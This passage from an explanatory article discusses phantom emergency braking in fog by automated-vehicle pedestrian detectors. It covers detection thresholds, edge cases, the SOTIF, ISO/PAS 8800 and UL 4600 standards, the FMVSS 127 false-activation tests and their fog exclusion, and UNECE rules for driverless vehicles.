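Suppose thicker fog lowers all eight scores by 0.2. Their order stays the same, so the average precision is still 81%. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the detector now makes one phantom detection and misses three people, just as it would with a threshold of 0.7 in the lighter fog. The car is now less likely to brake for a phantom pedestrian and more likely to hit a real one.

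The best setting, like the braking threshold, depends on how much harm a miss and a needless stop would each do. Only a detector that scores real people higher than signposts and mist can reduce both errors at once. A useful robustness test would therefore report phantom detections and misses separately for each level of fog, at the threshold the car uses on the road.

### Do rare situations ever run out?

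Better training can improve the ranking, but how much depends on how many unfamiliar situations remain. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an article in his newsletter on automated-vehicle safety, Koopman argues that the number of such situations is, for practical purposes, infinite. He compares training data to a record of a million lottery tickets, which will probably contain no jackpot even though jackpots exist and matter more than any other result. Severe crashes are similarly rare, and they have a huge number of different causes, each too unusual to appear in the data.

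Many of these situations combine ordinary things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. A model trained on plenty of pedestrians, poles and stop signs may still not learn to distinguish these two cases.

Koopman adds that training on a known problem may not fix it. He cites a *WIRED* article from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end models make unwanted behaviors harder to remove, but he presents this as speculation.

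A model may be able to handle situations that were not in its training data. More varied data cover more situations, and a model trained on very varied images can also learn what new scenes have in common with old ones. Mallak and Maalouf's driving tests support this, since features from large pretrained models greatly improved driving in unfamiliar conditions.

A small calculation shows why the two sides can interpret the same progress differently. Suppose 1,000 kinds of unusual situation each occur once per million kilometres, and a million other kinds each occur once per billion. Each group produces one unusual situation per 1,000 kilometres. After a fleet has driven $n$ kilometres, the chance that it has never met a given kind that occurs at rate $r$ per kilometre is about $e^{-rn}$. This gives the following results.

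| Distance driven by the fleet | New kinds of situation per 1,000 km |
|---|---|
| 1 million km | 1.37 |
| 10 million km | 0.99 |
| 100 million km | 0.90 |
| 1 billion km | 0.37 |
| 10 billion km | Almost none |

Increasing the driving from 10 million to 100 million kilometres removes only 9% of the surprises. The supply is finite in this example, but it is effectively endless for a company that can't wait for a billion kilometres. But if the model handles nine out of ten new situations correctly because they resemble old ones, the number that cause trouble falls tenfold at every distance driven. Real roads also change, so some situations will be new however much data a company has.

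Part of Koopman's argument is true by definition. He counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, and says that any mistake made without an equipment defect must involve one. By that definition, a phantom detection in ordinary sunshine is an edge case too, and no evidence could show that a model had erred on something familiar. He asks, more usefully, whether engineers can catch enough of these cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks robotaxis are easily a decade away from that, if they can get there at all.

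The reply seems stronger for ordinary fog, because it is common, companies can record it, and it changes appearances in a regular way. Koopman's argument fits combinations of conditions better, such as a signpost in drifting mist with headlights behind it, because nobody can record all of them. Neither argument helps much with fog that hides the scene completely, because more data can't restore the missing information.

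Koopman regards remote assistants, people who advise a car from a distance, as necessary for the cases that training misses. They could help a car that has already stopped for a phantom but couldn't prevent the stop, because a car at 72 km/h covers 30 metres in 1.5 seconds and an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the scene. The car also has to detect that it needs help, and Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in the cases that training misses.

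### A hazard without a broken part

If unfamiliar situations can't be ruled out, engineers need a way to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 26262, the standard for traditional functional safety, deals with malfunctions such as a frozen camera or a short circuit. It fits the fog error badly because the camera delivers its image and the network processes it without malfunctioning. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DriveSOTIF*, place such misreadings under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). They list unintended emergency braking as one possible result and fog as one condition that increases the risk.

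ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the main standard for SOTIF. It traces a hazard to a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the system's specification or performance, and a triggering condition, which is the circumstance that makes that weakness cause dangerous behaviour. In the fog example, the functional insufficiency is the detector's tendency to confuse mist or posts with people, and the triggering condition is fog.

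1. The team describes the function and its operational design domain (ODD). The car brakes for pedestrians and may drive at 72 km/h in fog with at least 100 metres of visibility.
2. It lists what could go wrong, including hard braking for nobody and failing to brake for somebody. For each, it considers how serious the harm would be and whether people nearby could avoid it. A driver one second behind has little chance of avoiding a car that brakes at 8 m/s².
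3. It looks for triggering conditions. "Fog" is too vague to test, so the team writes down something like "patchy fog with 100 to 200 metres of visibility, a signpost within 40 metres and headlights behind it".
4. It changes the design. It might add a radar check, brake gently until later frames confirm the person, or lower the permitted speed.
5. It tests the conditions on its list, then searches for ones that nobody thought of, and compares the remaining risk with a target.

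ISO 21448 divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and not hazardous, and aims to make both hazardous groups acceptably small. The unknown group is harder to assess because testing a list of known scenarios can't measure it. Suppose the target is less than one needless emergency stop per 100,000 kilometres of foggy driving. By the rule of three used earlier for the Tesla complaints, the team would need about 300,000 foggy kilometres without such a stop to be 95% confident of meeting the target. If 1% of normal driving takes place in fog, that requires 30 million kilometres of driving in all. Simulation is much cheaper, but it can only reveal phantoms that its model of fog can produce.

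The team could instead exclude fog from the operational design domain (ODD). The car would then have to detect falling visibility, but this would not remove the trigger, since light mist may already contain the patches that cause phantom detections. The standard accepts analysis, simulation, track tests and road driving as evidence and leaves most numerical targets to the manufacturer. A team could therefore follow every step and still produce a car that brakes needlessly too often, if the target for needless braking was weak.

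Huang and colleagues tried to get vision-language models to identify such risks from pictures. They fine-tuned several on 1,114 images with 5,570 questions about perception hazards and suitable responses, such as slowing down when poor visibility hides lane markings. Proprietary models generated the questions and answers, and people reviewed them. The scoring relied partly on word overlap between a model's answers and the reference answers, which is a poor way to detect hallucinated objects because "two pedestrians ahead, slow down" and "no pedestrians ahead, slow down" share four of their five words. The pictures also came from a collection chosen for its perception hazards, so a model could learn to warn about everything.

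### Standards for AI components and whole vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers the machine-learning parts of road vehicles and extends the safety process to matters that older standards hardly touch, such as how a team collects and labels its data, what kinds of error a model makes and how the team will monitor it after release. For fog, the team would give evidence on whether the training data cover every density that the operational design domain (ODD) permits, and whether the labels include people whom the fog hides from the annotators. Even with good data, the team has to argue that the remaining errors won't make the vehicle unsafe.

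UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, applies to the whole automated vehicle. Koopman led much of its drafting. It requires a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim about safety. It doesn't prescribe a specific fog test or a maximum number of false detections. A manufacturer might claim that its car won't brake dangerously for false detections in permitted fog, and support this with separate error counts, braking tests and records from the road. An independent assessor can then question whether the simulated fog was realistic or whether the tests included vehicles behind the car. This approach suits a problem with so many possible triggers, but an assessor who isn't rigorous may accept a poorly supported argument.

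These two documents and ISO 21448 legally bind a manufacturer only if a regulator or a contract requires them.

### The US test for needless braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 is binding, and it tests for false braking directly. It will require automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, on new cars and other light vehicles in the United States. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online text of the regulation, describes two false-activation tests, both at 80 km/h in daylight:

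- The car approaches a steel plate, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick, lying flat on the road like those that cover roadworks.
- The car drives through a 4.5-metre gap between two stationary dummy vehicles.

Testers run each test with and without pressing the brake pedal. The car fails if its automatic system adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to the braking that the driver's pedal would produce, so the test allows some needless braking. If a car brakes at just under the limit from 80 km/h, a driver behind who reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 m/s² loses only about 4 metres of the gap. The limit seems well chosen for avoiding rear-end crashes.

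The standard also tests for failure to brake. A car that never brakes would pass both false-activation tests but hit the adult and child mannequins in the pedestrian tests, which go up to 65 km/h by day and by night. Manufacturers therefore cannot eliminate false alarms simply by raising the threshold, at least in good weather.

The US federal standard for automatic emergency braking doesn't prevent false braking in fog. Its text in the eCFR excludes testing during precipitation or when fog, smoke or ash affects visibility. Its two false-activation tests use a steel plate and parked vehicles, which are well-known sources of misleading radar echoes, so a camera system that mistakes mist for a person could pass both. The standard requires braking for pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h, which just includes the 72 km/h of the fog example, but only under its test conditions, which exclude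 the fog.

The standard requires a warning light when a blocked sensor degrades the system. Water droplets on a camera lens would probably count as a blockage, but fog between the car and a pedestrian probably would not.

Clear-weather testing makes some sense given the crashes the rule is meant to prevent. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) reports that 72% of fatal rear-end crashes occurred without adverse weather, and estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives a year. But those crashes mostly involve drivers who braked too late, so they are weak evidence about the conditions in which an automatic system brakes when nothing is in its way.

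NHTSA also considered replacing the false-activation tests with documentation of the manufacturer's development process or a requirement to store data, but the standard kept the track tests. Stored data might have been more useful for fog, since it could have shown what a car detected before it braked on a real road.

Manufacturers currently have until 1 September 2029 to comply, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving these dates to 2031 and 2032 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Despite that title, the extension was still only a proposal in early December. The agency says current systems struggle to avoid collisions consistently at high speed and in low light. It has asked the public for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, so the final version could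 still change how the standard deals with phantoms.

An industry group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the rule in court in January 2025. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) reported in April, in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, that the case had been on hold since February 2025. Safety campaigners want the original date. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposed extension an "unnecessary delay". Both positions involve the same trade-off as the detection threshold, between the risk that an unreliable system brakes when nobody is there and the risk that a car without a good system hits someone.

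### International rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. It consists of two related texts, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185. Regulation 185 has not yet taken effect. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the participating countries on 30 July 2026, and it will become a regulation at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

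According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on a safety case, a safety management system and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the global text as requiring evidence from virtual, track and real-world testing. A manufacturer could therefore submit results from simulated fog, which FMVSS 127 does not provide for. It could also choose fog that its car handles well, so the rigour of the assessment depends heavily on how closely the approving authority examines that choice.

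Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs covers ODDs as well as normal, critical and failure situations. A manufacturer that excludes dense fog from its ODD should expect to explain how the car detects that limit and what it does there. Unlike a common legal limit on visibility, this limit may vary between manufacturers, with one setting it at 50 metres and another at 200. A proposed amendment from June 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers describe how they handle failures, for example through fallback operation, redundancy and diverse systems.

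The January draft compared the system with a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. In fog, that is a low standard for perception, because people did badly in DriveBench's simulated fog. It is a higher standard for behaviour, because a careful driver who can't see much slows down and rarely makes an emergency stop on an empty road.

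In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that a car should stop handing over control and seek a minimal risk condition if its user is not in a suitable position to take over. GlobalAutoRegs lists this proposal alongside another that calls for measurable categories of reportable events and indicators that give warning before a crash. Depending on how regulators define those categories, manufacturers might have to report a needless emergency stop in fog even when nobody hits the car.
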